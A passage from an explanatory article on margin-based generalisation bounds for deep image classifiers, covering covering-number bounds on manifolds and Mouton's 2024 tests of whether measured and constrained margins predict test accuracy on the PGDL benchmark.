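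4. Errors can occur only in cells without a training input. As the training set grows, a new input becomes less likely to land in one of those.

With $m$ training inputs, the following bound holds with probability at least $1 - \eta$:

$$\text{generalisation error} \le \sqrt{\frac{2\log 2 \cdot C\,\mathcal{N}(\gamma/2)}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\eta)}{m}}.$$

The bound does not involve the network's depth or its number of weights. These matter only through the margin. But the covering number can be enormous. If the data lie on a regular $k$-dimensional manifold, it is at most $(c/\rho)^k$, where the constant $c$ describes the manifold, and the leading term becomes

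$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log 2 \cdot C\,(2c/\gamma)^k}{m}}.$$

On a $k$-dimensional manifold, halving the margin multiplies the bound's leading term by $2^{k/2}$. For $k = 20$, that is a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and offsetting it would take about a million times as many training inputs. With ten classes, $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the leading term falls below 1 only with more than 14.5 million training inputs. With $\gamma = 0.5$, that requires about 15 trillion. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so with fewer inputs the bound gives no information.

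The bound also depends on the smallest margin in the training set, so one image very close to the boundary can make it useless. In the logistic regression that Wu and Yu studied, the smallest margin grew during training while the average shrank, so the bound would have improved even as most images became easier to attack.

A network with a small margin can still generalise well, because the bound is only an upper limit on its error. The ordinary network that Zhang and colleagues tested had tiny margins but was accurate on new images.

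#### Testing the prediction

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) tested whether measured margins predict which of several trained networks will do best on new data. The main tests used PGDL, a public benchmark with groups of trained image classifiers that a measure has to rank using only their weights and training data. In many cases, large margins did not correlate strongly with test set performance, whether the distances were measured between images or in the hidden layers.

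Mislabelled data can complicate the relationship. In a separate experiment, Mouton trained networks on images with wrong labels or added noise and found that the two kinds of corruption affected margins very differently. Training images with wrong labels had especially small margins. This is expected given the ceiling on margins, because a mislabelled image of a cat probably lies close to correctly labelled images of cats.

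Constrained margins measure the distance to the boundary only along the data's principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. They were generally more predictive than any other margin-based measure and also outperformed other current measures on the benchmark. This makes sense if new images differ from the training images mainly in those directions. An attacker can exploit a nearby boundary in a direction in which natural images hardly vary, but ordinary test images will rarely cross it.

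The same margin can be a good measure of security against attacks but a poor predictor of test accuracy. Mouton studied only small images and fairly small networks (the convolutional ones had at most 12 layers), so constrained margins may not predict generalisation as well in larger networks.
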